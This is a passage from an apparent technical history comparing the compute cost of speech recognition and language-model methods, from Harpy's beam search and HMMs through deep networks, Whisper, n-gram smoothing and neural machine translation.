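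The comparison also put Hearsay-I at a disadvantage, because Dragon had no module for meaning and Lowerre, who ran the tests, switched off the one in Hearsay-I. Reddy reports that after careful training for chess, Hearsay-I got only 7% of words wrong and used 2 MIPSS. Dragon got 6% of words wrong on its chess test and used about 14 MIPSS. The conditions may have differed in other ways, but these results come closest to comparing the two systems at equal performance. On this task, Dragon needed about seven times as much computation to reach about the same accuracy as Hearsay-I did with knowledge of chess and careful preparation.

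That preparation was specific to chess, though. Hearsay-I got only a third of the words right on the speech analysis task, which it had not been developed for, while Dragon got 84%.

### Harpy and beam search

Lowerre studied which features of the two systems helped most and combined them in Harpy. His thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), describes how he kept Dragon's single network but searched only a few of the best paths at a time. This method became known as beam search.

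*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues) describes how Harpy searched its network of states. At each step, Harpy had a set of active states, each with a score for the best path that reached it. It moved to all the states that could follow them, scored these against the next piece of sound, and dropped any whose score was worse than the best by more than a fixed amount. The search was fast when one path was clearly ahead, and slower when several words sounded alike, because more states survived. Harpy typically had to match only about 3% of the states in its network.

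Harpy's network had 15,000 states for its 1,011-word task. For a network of that size, Baker's formula gives a running time of about 1,026 times the length of the utterance. At 0.29 million instructions per second, this is almost 300 MIPSS, so even Baker's full search might have used about as much as the budget allowed, while Harpy used 28 MIPSS. The estimate is rough because the two systems defined their states differently, but it suggests that Lowerre's changes reduced the computation by about a factor of ten.

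Besides using beam search, Harpy saved computation by grouping similar neighbouring frames into longer segments, so it updated the states less often. It also merged duplicate parts of the network and no longer compared every moment of speech with every type of sound. Some of the work moved to an earlier stage. Building the network took 13 hours on a PDP-10, but it had to be done only once for each task.

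Beam search can miss the best path. A correct sentence that starts with an unclear word may score so poorly at first that the search drops it before reaching later words that could raise its score. Lowerre's group chose the cutoff by trial and error. In practice the loss was small, and Harpy misunderstood 5% of sentences, half of what the 1971 goals allowed.

### The final systems

Erman and colleagues also reproduce figures for four systems at the end of the programme in 1976. Hearsay-II was a more elaborate successor to Hearsay-I, with more independent modules that communicated through a shared record of their guesses. Bolt Beranek and Newman built HWIM, and the System Development Corporation (SDC) built the last system. Both systems also relied heavily on hand-written knowledge. The branching factor is the average number of words that the grammar allows next, so a larger number means a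 harder task.

| System | Sentences misunderstood | MIPSS | Branching factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 28 | 33 |
| Hearsay-II | 9% (26% with the harder grammar) | 85 | 33 (46) |
| SDC | 76% | 92 | 105 |
| HWIM | 56% | 500 | 196 |

Only Harpy and Hearsay-II had the same task and test sentences. HWIM used 18 times as many instructions as Harpy, but its grammar allowed six times as many words at each point in a sentence, so the difference doesn't show how much computation HWIM's method would have needed for Harpy's task.

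Harpy was more accurate than Hearsay-II and used about a third as much compute. Improvements over the following three months brought Hearsay-II down to 60 MIPSS, still twice as much as Harpy. Reddy gives a wider range, with Hearsay-II 2 to 20 times slower than Harpy.

Erman and colleagues, who had built Hearsay-II, suggest three reasons for Harpy's higher accuracy. Its efficient network let it explore more possibilities before ruling any out. It had better rules for how sounds change where two words meet, which they thought Hearsay-II could have used too. Its developers had also tested and adjusted it much more, partly because each test run took less computation. Only the first reason concerns the search method itself. A comparison of the finished systems doesn't show that Harpy's lower compute per run also helped its developers improve it.

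### Sutton's account of the contest

Sutton describes a contest between methods that used human knowledge and newer statistical methods that "did much more computation". His description fits Dragon and Hearsay-I, since Dragon used several times as much computation and made fewer errors. It doesn't fit the final result, because Harpy won with less computation than any of the knowledge-based systems in the table.

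Harpy is also a doubtful example of a statistical method. Lowerre removed the transition probabilities, so Harpy's network recorded which sounds could follow one another but not how often they did. Reddy says that the systems after Dragon did not use the Markov model. People still wrote the grammar and the rules for joining words, although Harpy learned some of its pronunciations and sound patterns from recordings with human help.

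Even Dragon learned less from data than its theory allowed. Baker's thesis explains how to estimate the probabilities from recordings, but the version he tested gave equal probability to all the moves leading into the same grammatical state. He picked the examples of each sound by hand and turned differences between sounds into probabilities with a formula he calls arbitrary. Dragon's advantage over Hearsay-I therefore came mainly from searching all the possibilities in one network. This supports Sutton's argument about search but is weaker evidence for statistical learning.

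Reddy's lesson was almost the opposite of Sutton's. He considered speech understanding one of the few examples in AI where adding knowledge made a system faster as well as more accurate. In retrospect, he also thought that Hearsay-I's organisation would have been good enough to meet the 1971 goals if the system had included the later knowledge about speech sounds. Nobody tested this. If he was right, Hearsay-I's poor results came partly from the limited knowledge in its modules and not only from its search method.

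The comparison reversed within two years. In 1974, Dragon, which recognised speech by searching a single network, took several times as much compute to run as the older system. By 1976, a descendant of Dragon needed about a third as much as the best knowledge-based rival. Someone who had looked only at Dragon would have concluded that searching a single network needed a lot of compute.

### From IBM to the personal computer

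IBM was developing a more fully statistical recogniser at the same time, and Baker finished editing his thesis there. He describes the IBM recogniser as having a statistical model of the language, a pronunciation dictionary with statistical rules, a procedure for matching sounds, and a search for the most probable sequence of words. The search used a stack decoder, which keeps a list of partial sentences and extends the most promising one. Baker pointed out that such methods have no useful upper limit on their running time. On a difficult sentence, the program can return to one abandoned possibility after another, and it sometimes has to stop without finishing.

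Baker later co-founded Dragon Systems. *The Dragon Continuous Speech Recognition System*, by Bamberg, Chow and colleagues, describes the company's 1990 recogniser, which ran on a personal computer and transcribed reports on breast X-rays. By this time, statistics had replaced much of the hand-written knowledge. HMMs represented each speech sound in the context of its neighbours, and counts of words and word pairs from about 40 million words of radiology reports replaced the grammar. The words shared a stock of about 2,000 basic sound patterns, so adding a word to the vocabulary did not require recording it.

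The first version took 60 times as long as the speech. The researchers had also tried a stack decoder, but found it considerably less efficient on this task than extending all the surviving paths together, as Harpy had done. The largest saving came from a quick preliminary check that selected, from a vocabulary of 842 words, an average of 48 that might start at a given frame. Only these went on to the full HMM search. Bamberg and colleagues credit this check with a tenfold speed-up. More efficient code contributed a factor of two, and rewriting some routines in assembly language another 1.5. Together these three changes made the program about 30 times faster, and better hardware added a factor of two to three.

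On a 386 computer, which they rated at 8 million instructions per second, the finished program took 2.8 times as long as the speech. On a 486, rated at 15 million, it took 1.5 times as long. Both results come to about 22 million instructions per second of speech (MIPSS). With an additional processor board, the program took 1.1 times as long as the speech.

Harpy had used 28 MIPSS for a vocabulary of similar size, with a word error rate of 3%. The 1990 system got 3.4% of words wrong in a test with a single speaker. Its task was harder in one way, because doctors' reports don't follow a small artificial grammar. The comparison is approximate, since a PDP-10 and a 386 have different instructions and a separate board did the initial sound analysis in 1990. But it suggests that a full HMM recogniser eventually needed no more compute to run than Harpy for a similar error rate. Before the thirtyfold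 saving from better software, it would have needed roughly 500 to 700 MIPSS, well above the 1971 budget.

Faster machines were just as necessary. The 486 carried out about 50 times as many instructions per second as the PDP-10 on which Baker tested the original Dragon. Even the finished 1990 program would have taken almost four minutes to transcribe a three-second sentence on the PDP-10.

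## Speech recognition from hidden Markov models to deep networks

HMMs remained the basis of speech recognition for twenty years after the 1990 Dragon recogniser. According to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, by Xuedong Huang, Baker and Reddy, the best systems before 2010 typically used mixtures of Gaussians for the emission probabilities, which score how well a frame of sound fits each state. Deep networks replaced the mixtures first and the rest of the recogniser later. The first networks needed more compute than mixtures trained on the same recordings, but they were much more accurate, and mixtures had to be far larger to match them.

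### What the network replaced

A Gaussian is a bell-shaped distribution with a mean and a variance. One bell can't cover all the ways people pronounce a sound, so a Gaussian mixture model adds up several:

p(x | s) = Σ w_k · N(x; μ_k, σ_k²)

Here x is the frame, s is the HMM state, and w_k is the weight of the k-th Gaussian, which has mean μ_k and variance σ_k². Each state has its own mixture. Recognisers have thousands of states because they model each sound separately for each pair of neighbouring sounds, merging only the cases that sound alike.

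A deep neural network replaces all of these mixtures with one model. It takes in the current frame and several frames on either side, and passes them through a series of hidden layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and squashes the total to a number between 0 and 1. The last layer gives the probability of every HMM state, given the sound. The HMM needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

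p(x | s) = p(s | x) · p(x) / p(s).

Since p(x) is the same for every state, it doesn't affect which path through the HMM is best. The program only has to divide each output by how often its state occurs in the training data. The search, the pronunciation dictionary and the language model stay the same.

Researchers had already combined HMMs with neural networks around 1990, usually with a single hidden layer, but these systems performed worse than mixtures. According to *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012), mixtures won because they took less computation to train, the work was easy to divide among many machines, and researchers found good ways to adapt them to individual speakers. So the method that needed less compute won at first, partly for that reason. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in a joint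 review by four research groups, add that neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms of the time could train networks with many hidden layers on large amounts of speech.

### Multiplications per frame

Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, compared the two methods on recorded phone calls. Their mixture system had 9,304 states with 40 Gaussians each, and described a frame with 39 numbers. For each number, the program subtracts the mean, squares the difference and multiplies it by a constant that depends on the variance. That is two multiplications, so scoring one 10-millisecond frame takes

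9,304 × 40 × 39 × 2 ≈ 29 million multiplications.

The network took in 11 frames, or 429 numbers, and had seven hidden layers of 2,048 units and one output for each state. It needs one multiplication per weight:

429 × 2,048 + 6 × 2,048² + 2,048 × 9,304 ≈ 45 million multiplications.

The network therefore needed about 1.6 times as many multiplications if both systems scored every state. In practice the difference was larger, because beam search lets a recogniser skip the mixtures of most states. If it scores a tenth of the states, the mixtures take 2.9 million multiplications. The network can skip the outputs for the other states too, but its hidden layers have to run in full on every frame, which takes 26 million. It would need about 28 million in total, almost ten times as many as the mixtures.

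At 100 frames per second, 45 million multiplications per frame come to 4.5 billion for each second of speech. Hinton and colleagues report that a network-based recogniser on an ordinary processor at first took 1.6 seconds to process one second of speech, which engineers cut to 0.21 seconds by storing the weights in 8 bits and using faster processor instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that carries out many multiplications at once, took 0.066 seconds. These changes made the multiplications faster without reducing their number.

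Results that Hinton and colleagues collected for several networks show that the extra multiplications don't explain the gain in accuracy. All the models in this table learned from the same 309 hours of phone calls.

| Model | Multiplications per frame | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 29 million | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame of input | 44 million | 29.4% |
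| Network with one hidden layer, 11 frames | 45 million | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers, 11 frames | 45 million | 19.6% |
| The same, after improving the training labels | 45 million | 18.6% |
| The same, keeping only a third of the weights | 15 million | 18.5% |

The network with one hidden layer and one frame of input used more compute than the mixtures and did worse. Arranging the same number of weights in seven layers instead of one reduced errors by almost a quarter. The last network in the table needs about half as many multiplications as the mixtures and makes a third fewer errors. But its developers had to train the full network before they could remove weights, and chips usually multiply scattered weights less efficiently than complete grids of them.

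### The first results and what they cost

The first success with a large vocabulary came from a small dataset. Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011), in *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs*, trained a network with five hidden layers on 24 hours of spoken searches from Microsoft's Bing. It got 5.8 percentage points more sentences right than a strong mixture system. Hinton and colleagues put this result together with four others:

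| Task | Hours of training speech | Errors with mixtures | Errors with a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search (sentences wrong) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Phone calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% (from many more hours) | 12.3% |

*Pipelined Back-Propagation for Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Eversole and colleagues, 2012) has the best figures on training time. On one GPU, a network of the size described above took 5.4 days to train on the 309 hours of phone calls. The largest network in the paper, with 156 million weights, took 59 days to train on 2,000 hours.

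The papers don't give the number of operations, but we can estimate it. Training takes about six operations per weight for each frame. A newer GPU processed 24 hours of speech in 59 minutes, which implies a speed of 6.6 × 10^11 FLOP/s. The older GPU was about 30% slower, so the 5.4 days of training used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, and the 59 days used a little over 2 × 10^18. Google's figures imply a similar speed of about 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, since Jaitly and colleagues needed about 321 hours on one GPU for a single pass through their voice data.

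None of these papers reports how long the mixtures took to train. Scoring every Gaussian on every frame would take about 58 million operations per frame, counting additions as well as multiplications, so a high estimate for ten passes through 309 hours of speech is about 6 × 10^16 FLOP. The real figure was probably much lower, because the transcripts allow the program to skip most of the states. The network depended on a finished mixture system to label each frame of the training speech with an HMM state, so its total training compute includes the compute used to train the mixtures.

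The 59 days of training overstate how much computation the networks needed, because their training was harder to split across machines. Baum-Welch training for mixtures processes a large batch of speech before each update, so hundreds of servers can each take a share. The network's weights change after every few hundred frames, and with about 100 million weights, each server would have to send and receive some 800 megabytes at every change. Chen and colleagues partly avoided this by putting different layers on different GPUs, which made training 3.3 times faster with four GPUs. A mixture system that needed the same number of operations could have finished much sooner on more machines.

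### Giving the mixtures more data

The networks' better results on the same recordings do not show whether mixtures would have caught up with more data or more compute. Chen and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 2,000 hours of phone calls. The best mixture system that transcribed each call in a single pass got 20.5% of words wrong, compared with 15.6% for the network. Even a network trained on only 309 hours did better than the mixture system, with 18.9% wrong. The mixture system used a technique called fMPE, which learns to adjust the numbers describing each frame, and which Chen and colleagues consider arguably similar to a neural network layer. Without fMPE, the error rate was 23.0%.

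Google's comparison supports the same conclusion. The network made 23% fewer errors than the mixture system, even though the mixture system had been trained on far more speech and had produced most of the transcripts used to train the network.

The mixtures did better in IBM's experiments on broadcast news, which Hinton and colleagues also describe. IBM compared a mixture model's usual inputs with inputs produced by a deep network. With 50 hours of speech, the network's inputs reduced the error rate from 18.8% to 17.5%. With 430 hours, they reduced it only from 16.0% to 15.5%. Before IBM applied the last of its refinements for mixtures, the differences had been 4.2 and 2.6 percentage points. More data and many years of engineering had therefore given the mixtures most of the improvement that this use of a network could provide. The experiment is a weaker test than the others because mixtures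 did the scoring in both systems.

Without more data, it does not seem that more compute would have helped the mixtures. Chen and colleagues report that the mixtures worked best with 9,304 states on 309 hours of speech. The network continued to improve with about 32,000 states, which lowered its error rate on a second test from 17.1% to 16.4% but doubled its training time.

According to Hinton and colleagues, each parameter in a large mixture applies to only a small fraction of the training frames and so has little data to learn from, while each weight in a network is affected by a large fraction of them. The network therefore learns more from the same recordings, but for the same reason it does more arithmetic on each frame.

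### Recognisers without an HMM

The networks of 2012 still relied on an HMM, a pronunciation dictionary and labels from an older system. End-to-end recognisers learn to convert sound directly to text. Deep Speech 2, which Baidu published in 2015, gives a probability for each letter at every step of the recording. Its training procedure adds up the probabilities of all the ways to spread the correct letters over the recording, so it doesn't need a label for each frame. The English version learned from about 12,000 hours of speech. Baidu's researchers reported that training one model took tens of exaFLOP, or a few times 10^19 FLOP. That is roughly ten times as much compute as the largest network of Chen and colleagues used, and over a hundred times as much as the network trained on 309 hours of speech.

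OpenAI's Whisper (2022) is a Transformer that learned from 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts, mostly from the internet. The part of its largest version that processes sound has about 630 million parameters and turns each 30-second segment into 1,500 positions. Training went through about 270 million segments, counting repeats. Six operations per parameter and position give

6 × 6.3 × 10^8 × 1,500 × 2.7 × 10^8 ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

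Including attention and the part of Whisper that writes the text raises the estimate of training compute to about 2 × 10^21. This is about 900 times as much as the largest network of 2012 used, so training compute doubled about once a year, half as fast as in Epoch AI's survey of notable learning systems. The compute needed to run a system grew much less. The part of Whisper that processes sound needs about 315 million multiplications for every 10 milliseconds of speech, seven times as many as the 2011 network.

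By 2025, some of the most accurate recognisers connected a network that processes audio to an existing large language model. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, which led a public ranking of English recognisers that summer, uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is almost 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 200 times the estimate for Whisper. Alibaba had trained the model for other purposes, so NVIDIA did not have to repeat the training. Whether to count this compute depends on whether the comparison covers everything the recogniser required or only what its developers added.

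### Scaling curves for sound

Error rates at a few sizes can't show how a method will improve with more compute. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) measured full scaling curves for two kinds of network, using 23,000 hours of voice commands Amazon had collected in people's homes. The models used the sound up to a given moment to predict ten consecutive frames. They did not transcribe speech, and their loss was the total absolute error of the predictions.

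The models shared the same design, except that one group used LSTMs, recurrent networks that carry a memory from frame to frame, and the other used Transformers. The Transformers had 2 to 11 layers, or about 0.4 million to 66 million parameters by the published formulas. Each run in the compute comparison stopped after 300,000 updates, less than one full pass through the recordings, so even the largest Transformer used at most a few times 10^18 FLOP.

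For each kind of network, Droppo and Elibol fitted a curve to the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute. Both curves had the same limit, a loss of 0.306 that no amount of compute could remove.

| Network | Scaling exponent | Fall in excess loss when compute doubles | Compute needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.167 | 10.9% | 63.5 times more |
| Transformer | 0.197 | 12.7% | 33.7 times more |

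LSTMs did better at small sizes, but the Transformers' curve was steeper. Droppo and Elibol expected Transformers to become more efficient eventually if the trends continued. With these exponents, the compute-equivalent gain is (C/C*)^0.15, where C* is the crossover compute. At ten times the crossover compute, the Transformer would match the LSTM's result with 1.4 times less compute. At a million times the crossover, which is far outside the range they tested, it would need about eight times less.

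Attention added little to the Transformers' compute at these sizes. An LSTM uses the same amount of compute on each frame however long the recording is, while a Transformer compares each frame with all the earlier ones it can use. In a layer with 704 units, the width of the largest Transformer, these comparisons take more compute than the rest of the layer only after 4,224 frames, or 42 seconds, which is much longer than most voice commands.

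A model that predicts sound well may not transcribe it equally well, and Droppo and Elibol left that question to later work. *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR* (2025) describes a later study of large multilingual recognisers in which model size, data and compute predicted transcription performance reasonably well. That supports using scaling curves for speech but doesn't confirm the difference between LSTMs and Transformers.

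### Entry, same performance and record

When deep networks entered speech recognition, they used more compute than the mixture models they replaced. The published sizes of the 2011 systems imply 45 million multiplications per frame for the deep network and 29 million for the mixture model. Training compute is estimated at about 2 × 10^17 FLOP for the deep network and probably less than 6 × 10^16 FLOP for the mixture model.

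At equal accuracy, whether the mixtures or the network needed more computation depends on the shortcuts used. In one published result, Gaussian mixtures matched the 18.6% error rate of the network trained on 309 hours of speech, but they used 2,000 hours of training speech, adaptation to each speaker, and several passes over each recording. With 18,004 states and 72 Gaussians per state, the mixtures needed about 101 million multiplications per frame in a single pass, more than twice as many as the network. If both systems score only a tenth of the states, the mixtures need 10 million and the network 28 million. Also removing two thirds of the network's weights evenly across its layers would reduce its total to about 9 million, slightly below the mixtures' total even without counting their extra passes.

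The training estimates also don't show which method needed less compute to reach the same performance. Ten full passes through 2,000 hours of speech would have taken the mixtures about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP, several times as much as the network. But if the mixtures scored only a few per cent of the states, they would have needed less than the network. The comparison also covers only the first generation of networks, because these papers don't show how little compute a later one would need to reach 18.6%.

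The record comparison is the clearest. Whisper used an estimated 2 × 10^21 FLOP, more than a thousand times even the generous estimate for the 2,000-hour mixtures, but it came ten years later, when hardware was cheaper and budgets were larger. Google's largest mixture system may have used more compute than the 2,000-hour one, but too little has been published about it to make a similar estimate.

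## Language models and translation from counting to neural networks

Speech recognisers also need a language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is, to choose between sentences that sound nearly alike. Translation programs need one to choose wording that reads naturally. For decades, developers built these models by counting short word sequences. Neural networks replaced the counts during the 2010s, and in translation they soon replaced the rest of the system too. Training them took far more compute than counting had, probably hundreds or thousands of times more.

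### Counting word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n words. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, so a 5-gram model uses the previous four. Its basic estimate is a ratio of two counts from the training text:

P(word | context) = count(context followed by word) / count(context).

Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, imagines a text that contains "party on" 20 times and "party on Stan Chen's birthday" once. Dividing the counts gives "Stan" a probability of 1/20 after "party on", which is much too high, and gives "Tuesday" a probability of zero if "party on Tuesday" never occurred. A zero is a serious problem in a speech recogniser because the program could never output "Tuesday" after "party on", however clearly someone said it.

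Smoothing moves some probability from sequences that appear in the text to ones that don't. The best-known method, Kneser-Ney smoothing, subtracts a fixed amount from every count. If the amount is 0.75, the count for "Stan" falls from 1 to 0.25 and its share from 5% to 1.25%. The model gives the freed probability to words that tend to follow a shorter context, in this case "on", so "Tuesday" now gets some.

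Training an n-gram model takes one pass over the text. In a 5-gram model, each word adds one to at most five counts, those for the word itself and for the sequences of two to five words that end with it. The program then goes through the finished table of counts once to smooth it. A second pass over the text would double every count and leave the ratios unchanged.

To predict a word, the program looks up a few entries in the table. It doesn't have to calculate the probabilities of all the other words, because smoothing has already made them add up to one. The main constraint is memory. The table can have more entries than the text has words, and developers often had to delete most of the entries.

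Researchers usually compare language models by perplexity, which is the inverse of the probability the model gives to each word of a new text, averaged geometrically:

perplexity = [P(word 1) × P(word 2) × ... × P(word T)]^(-1/T).

Suppose a model gives four successive words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This is the same uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely words each time, and a lower perplexity is better.

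### Replacing the table with a network

An n-gram model treats every word as unrelated to every other, so seeing "The cat is walking in the bedroom" in training does not raise the probability of "A dog was running in a room". Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues used this example in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003) to explain why they represented each word as a list of numbers, which the network learns along with its other parameters. Words with similar uses get similar numbers, so a training sentence about a cat also raises the probability of many sentences about dogs.

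In their larger experiment, the network predicted each word from the previous five. It had 100 numbers for each of these words, which makes 500 inputs, and a hidden layer of 60 units. The output layer calculated a score for each of the 17,964 words in the vocabulary, using both the hidden units and the inputs. The network then turned the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. This last step is why it has to score the whole vocabulary even to find the probability of one word. The output layer alone takes

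17,964 × (500 + 60) ≈ 10 million multiplications,

while the hidden layer takes only 30,000.

The network went through 14 million words of news five times, which took about three weeks on 40 processors. At six operations per weight for each word, that is

6 × 10^7 × 1.4 × 10^7 × 5 ≈ 4 × 10^15 FLOP.

Counting is harder to measure in FLOP because most of the work is sorting and storing. By 2013, a single machine could build a smoothed model from 126 billion tokens in 2.8 days, or about two microseconds per token. In that time, each processor core can carry out several thousand instructions. If we allow roughly 10,000 operations per word, counting the 14 million words would take 1.4 × 10^11 operations, so the network used about 30,000 times as many.

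The perplexity fell from 117 with the best n-gram model to 109 with the network when its probabilities were averaged with those of a 3-gram model. The gain was larger on the Brown corpus, a varied collection of about a million words, where perplexity fell from 312 to 252 in the same comparison. The network also benefited more from longer context. Using four previous words instead of two lowered its perplexity without the 3-gram model from 293 to 279, but lowered the Kneser-Ney model's only from 323 to 321.

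Bengio and a colleague soon developed a way to train a related network about 100 times faster, by scoring only a sample of the vocabulary at each step. With a similar saving, the original network would still have used several hundred times as many operations as counting.

### The One Billion Word test

Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, published a common test with about 0.8 billion words of news for training and a vocabulary of 793,471 words. They trained several kinds of n-gram model and a set of recurrent networks. Each recurrent network was combined with a second model that used word sequences directly, so these were partly n-gram systems. Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on the same text without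 a second model of this kind. In the table, the CPU results come from Chelba and colleagues and the GPU results from Jozefowicz and colleagues.

| Model | Hardware | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram, Kneser-Ney smoothing | 100 CPUs | 3 hours | 67.6 |
| Recurrent network, 256 units, with word sequences | 24 CPUs | 60 hours | 58.3 |
| Recurrent network, 1,024 units, with word sequences | 24 CPUs | 240 hours | 51.3 |
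| LSTM, 2,048 units, one pass | 32 GPUs | 1 hour | 60 |
| The same, five passes | 32 GPUs | 4 hours | 47.5 |
| The same, 50 passes | 32 GPUs | 34 hours | 43.7 |
| Best single LSTM | 32 GPUs | 3 weeks | 30.0 |

The recurrent networks of 2013 used 5 to 19 times as much processor time as the 5-gram model. Chelba and colleagues warn that the times are not strictly comparable, because the counting programs spent much of their time moving data between machines and reading files.

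The published sizes of the smaller LSTM allow a better estimate. For each word, its recurrent layer combines 512 numbers for the current word with 512 from memory, using four sets of weights for 2,048 units. It then compresses the result to 512 numbers. During training, the output layer scores the correct word and 8,192 randomly chosen ones. The multiplications per word are

4 × 2,048 × 1,024 + 2,048 × 512 + 8,193 × 512 ≈ 13.6 million.

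At six operations per word for each of these, one pass over the 0.83 billion words takes about 7 × 10^16 FLOP. A pass took about 40 minutes, so each GPU must have carried out roughly 9 × 10^11 FLOP/s. That is about a fifth of its maximum speed, which is plausible.

At 10,000 operations per word, the 5-gram model would have taken about 8 × 10^12 operations. The upper limit is 2 × 10^15, which assumes that all 100 processors did two billion useful operations per second for the whole three hours. The LSTM therefore used between 30 and 8,000 times as many operations in its first pass, after which it was already better than the 5-gram model. The ratio is probably nearer the upper end of that range, because the processors spent so much of their time moving data.

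The gap is far larger for the best single LSTM, which trained for three weeks. If its GPUs ran at the same speed, training took about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, which is at least 20,000 times as many operations as the 5-gram model, and perhaps several million times as many.

The gap in compute is similar when running the models. The smaller LSTM needs about 416 million multiplications per word because it has to score the full vocabulary, while the 5-gram model needs only a few table lookups. But the LSTM takes less memory, with 0.83 billion parameters against 1.76 billion for the 5-gram model. Developers often shrank n-gram tables to save space. When Chelba and colleagues cut the 5-gram table from 1.1 billion sequences to 15 million, the model's perplexity rose to 243.

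Chelba and colleagues shuffled the sentences, so a model can't use the previous sentence to help predict the next. This favours n-grams, which wouldn't have used it anyway. Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) point out in *No News is Good News* that the text is old news, and that models trained on more recent text do worse on it. The age of the text makes the test a poor measure of current models, but it doesn't affect a comparison between two methods trained on the same sentences.

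### From phrase tables to translation networks

Google's researchers say statistical translation, mostly in its phrase-based form, was the dominant approach for decades before 2016. A phrase-based system learns from sentences paired with their translations. It first estimates which words correspond, partly with the HMMs that speech recognisers used. Here the hidden state is the position of the matching word in the other language. The system then collects matching groups of words and stores them with their probabilities in a phrase table. Its other two parts are an n-gram model of the target language and a model of how phrases change order.

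To translate, the program tries different ways of dividing the sentence into phrases, translating them and arranging the results. It adds up a weighted score for each candidate:

score = λ1 × log(phrase probability) + λ2 × log(language model probability) + λ3 × log(reordering probability) + ...

Developers set the weights λ by repeatedly translating a sample of sentences with different values and keeping those that give the best translations. Each sentence has too many possible translations to try them all, so the program uses beam search, as Harpy did with speech.

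Brants, Popat and colleagues at Google pushed the counting part of such systems furthest. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007) describes a network of machines that counted up to 2 trillion tokens and stored up to 300 billion n-grams. They also simplified the smoothing with a method called Stupid Backoff, which uses the ratio of counts if the sequence occurs in the text, and otherwise moves to a shorter context and multiplies by a constant. The results don't add up to one, so they are scores rather than probabilities. At 10,000 operations per token, counting 2 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10^16 operations, fewer than the LSTM later used for a single pass through 0.8 billion words.

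A neural translation system replaces all these parts, including the phrase table and the separate language model, with one network. An encoder turns the source sentence into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. A decoder then produces the translation one piece at a time. Before each piece, a mechanism called attention compares the decoder's current state with every encoder vector and averages the vectors, giving more weight to the relevant ones.

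Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, describe the network that replaced Google's phrase-based system. It had eight LSTM layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder. Training a basic English-to-French version on 36 million sentence pairs took about six days on 96 GPUs. If these had run constantly at 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s each, their approximate maximum, the total would be

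96 × 518,400 seconds × 2.8 × 10^12 ≈ 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

The real figure was probably closer to 10^19 FLOP. Training took about 2 million steps of 128 sentence pairs. Judging by the layer sizes, each piece of the source and its counterpart in the translation together pass through roughly 200 million weights. With about 30 pieces per sentence, the total is roughly 9 × 10^18 FLOP.

This version scored 38.95 on BLEU, against 37.0 for the best phrase-based system. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Human raters saw a larger difference when they scored translations of 500 sentences. On average, they gave the phrase-based system 3.87 out of 6, a combination of eight of the networks 4.46, and human translators 4.82.

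Google also tested a single network against its own phrase-based service in six translation directions. The network closed about 60% of the gap in ratings between the old system and human translators, which Wu and colleagues report as about 60% fewer errors. From English to Spanish, for example, the rating rose from 4.89 to 5.43, and human translators got 5.50. The sentences were short and isolated, so the test provides little evidence about longer documents.

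*Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?* (Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Hoang, 2016) compares neural networks with phrase-based systems trained on the same text, about 11 million sentences from United Nations documents in six languages. The networks matched or beat the phrase-based systems in 29 of the 30 translation directions, with gains of 7 to 9 BLEU points whenever Chinese was involved. Each network took eight days to train on a single gaming GPU. If training ran at a tenth of the GPU's maximum speed, it used about 6 × 10^17 FLOP per network.

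The phrase-based systems would have used much less compute. For sentences of 30 words, the HMM considers about 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 combinations of positions per sentence pair. Five rounds in both directions, with ten operations per combination, come to roughly 3 × 10^13 operations. Choosing the weights would add about 10^14 if it meant translating 4,000 sentences a dozen times. These loose estimates omit some smaller steps, but they suggest that the network took thousands of times as much compute to train.

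### The cost of running a translator

The gap in running compute was far smaller in translation. Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues measured the speed of Moses, the standard phrase-based program, and two neural translation programs, one of which, AmuNMT, was their own.

| Program | Hardware | Words per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moses (phrase-based) | 16 CPU threads | 455 |
| Nematus (neural) | 16 CPU threads | 47 |
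| AmuNMT (neural) | 16 CPU threads | about 150 |
| AmuNMT | one GPU | 865 |
| AmuNMT with a shortlist of words | one GPU | 1,192 |
| AmuNMT with a shortlist of words | four GPUs | 4,423 |

On the same processors, the first neural program was about ten times slower than Moses, and better software reduced the gap to about three times. The shortlist also nearly doubled AmuNMT's speed on CPUs by limiting the output layer to about 1,250 likely words per sentence instead of 30,000. The program finds most of these words in a word translation table made with the older method.

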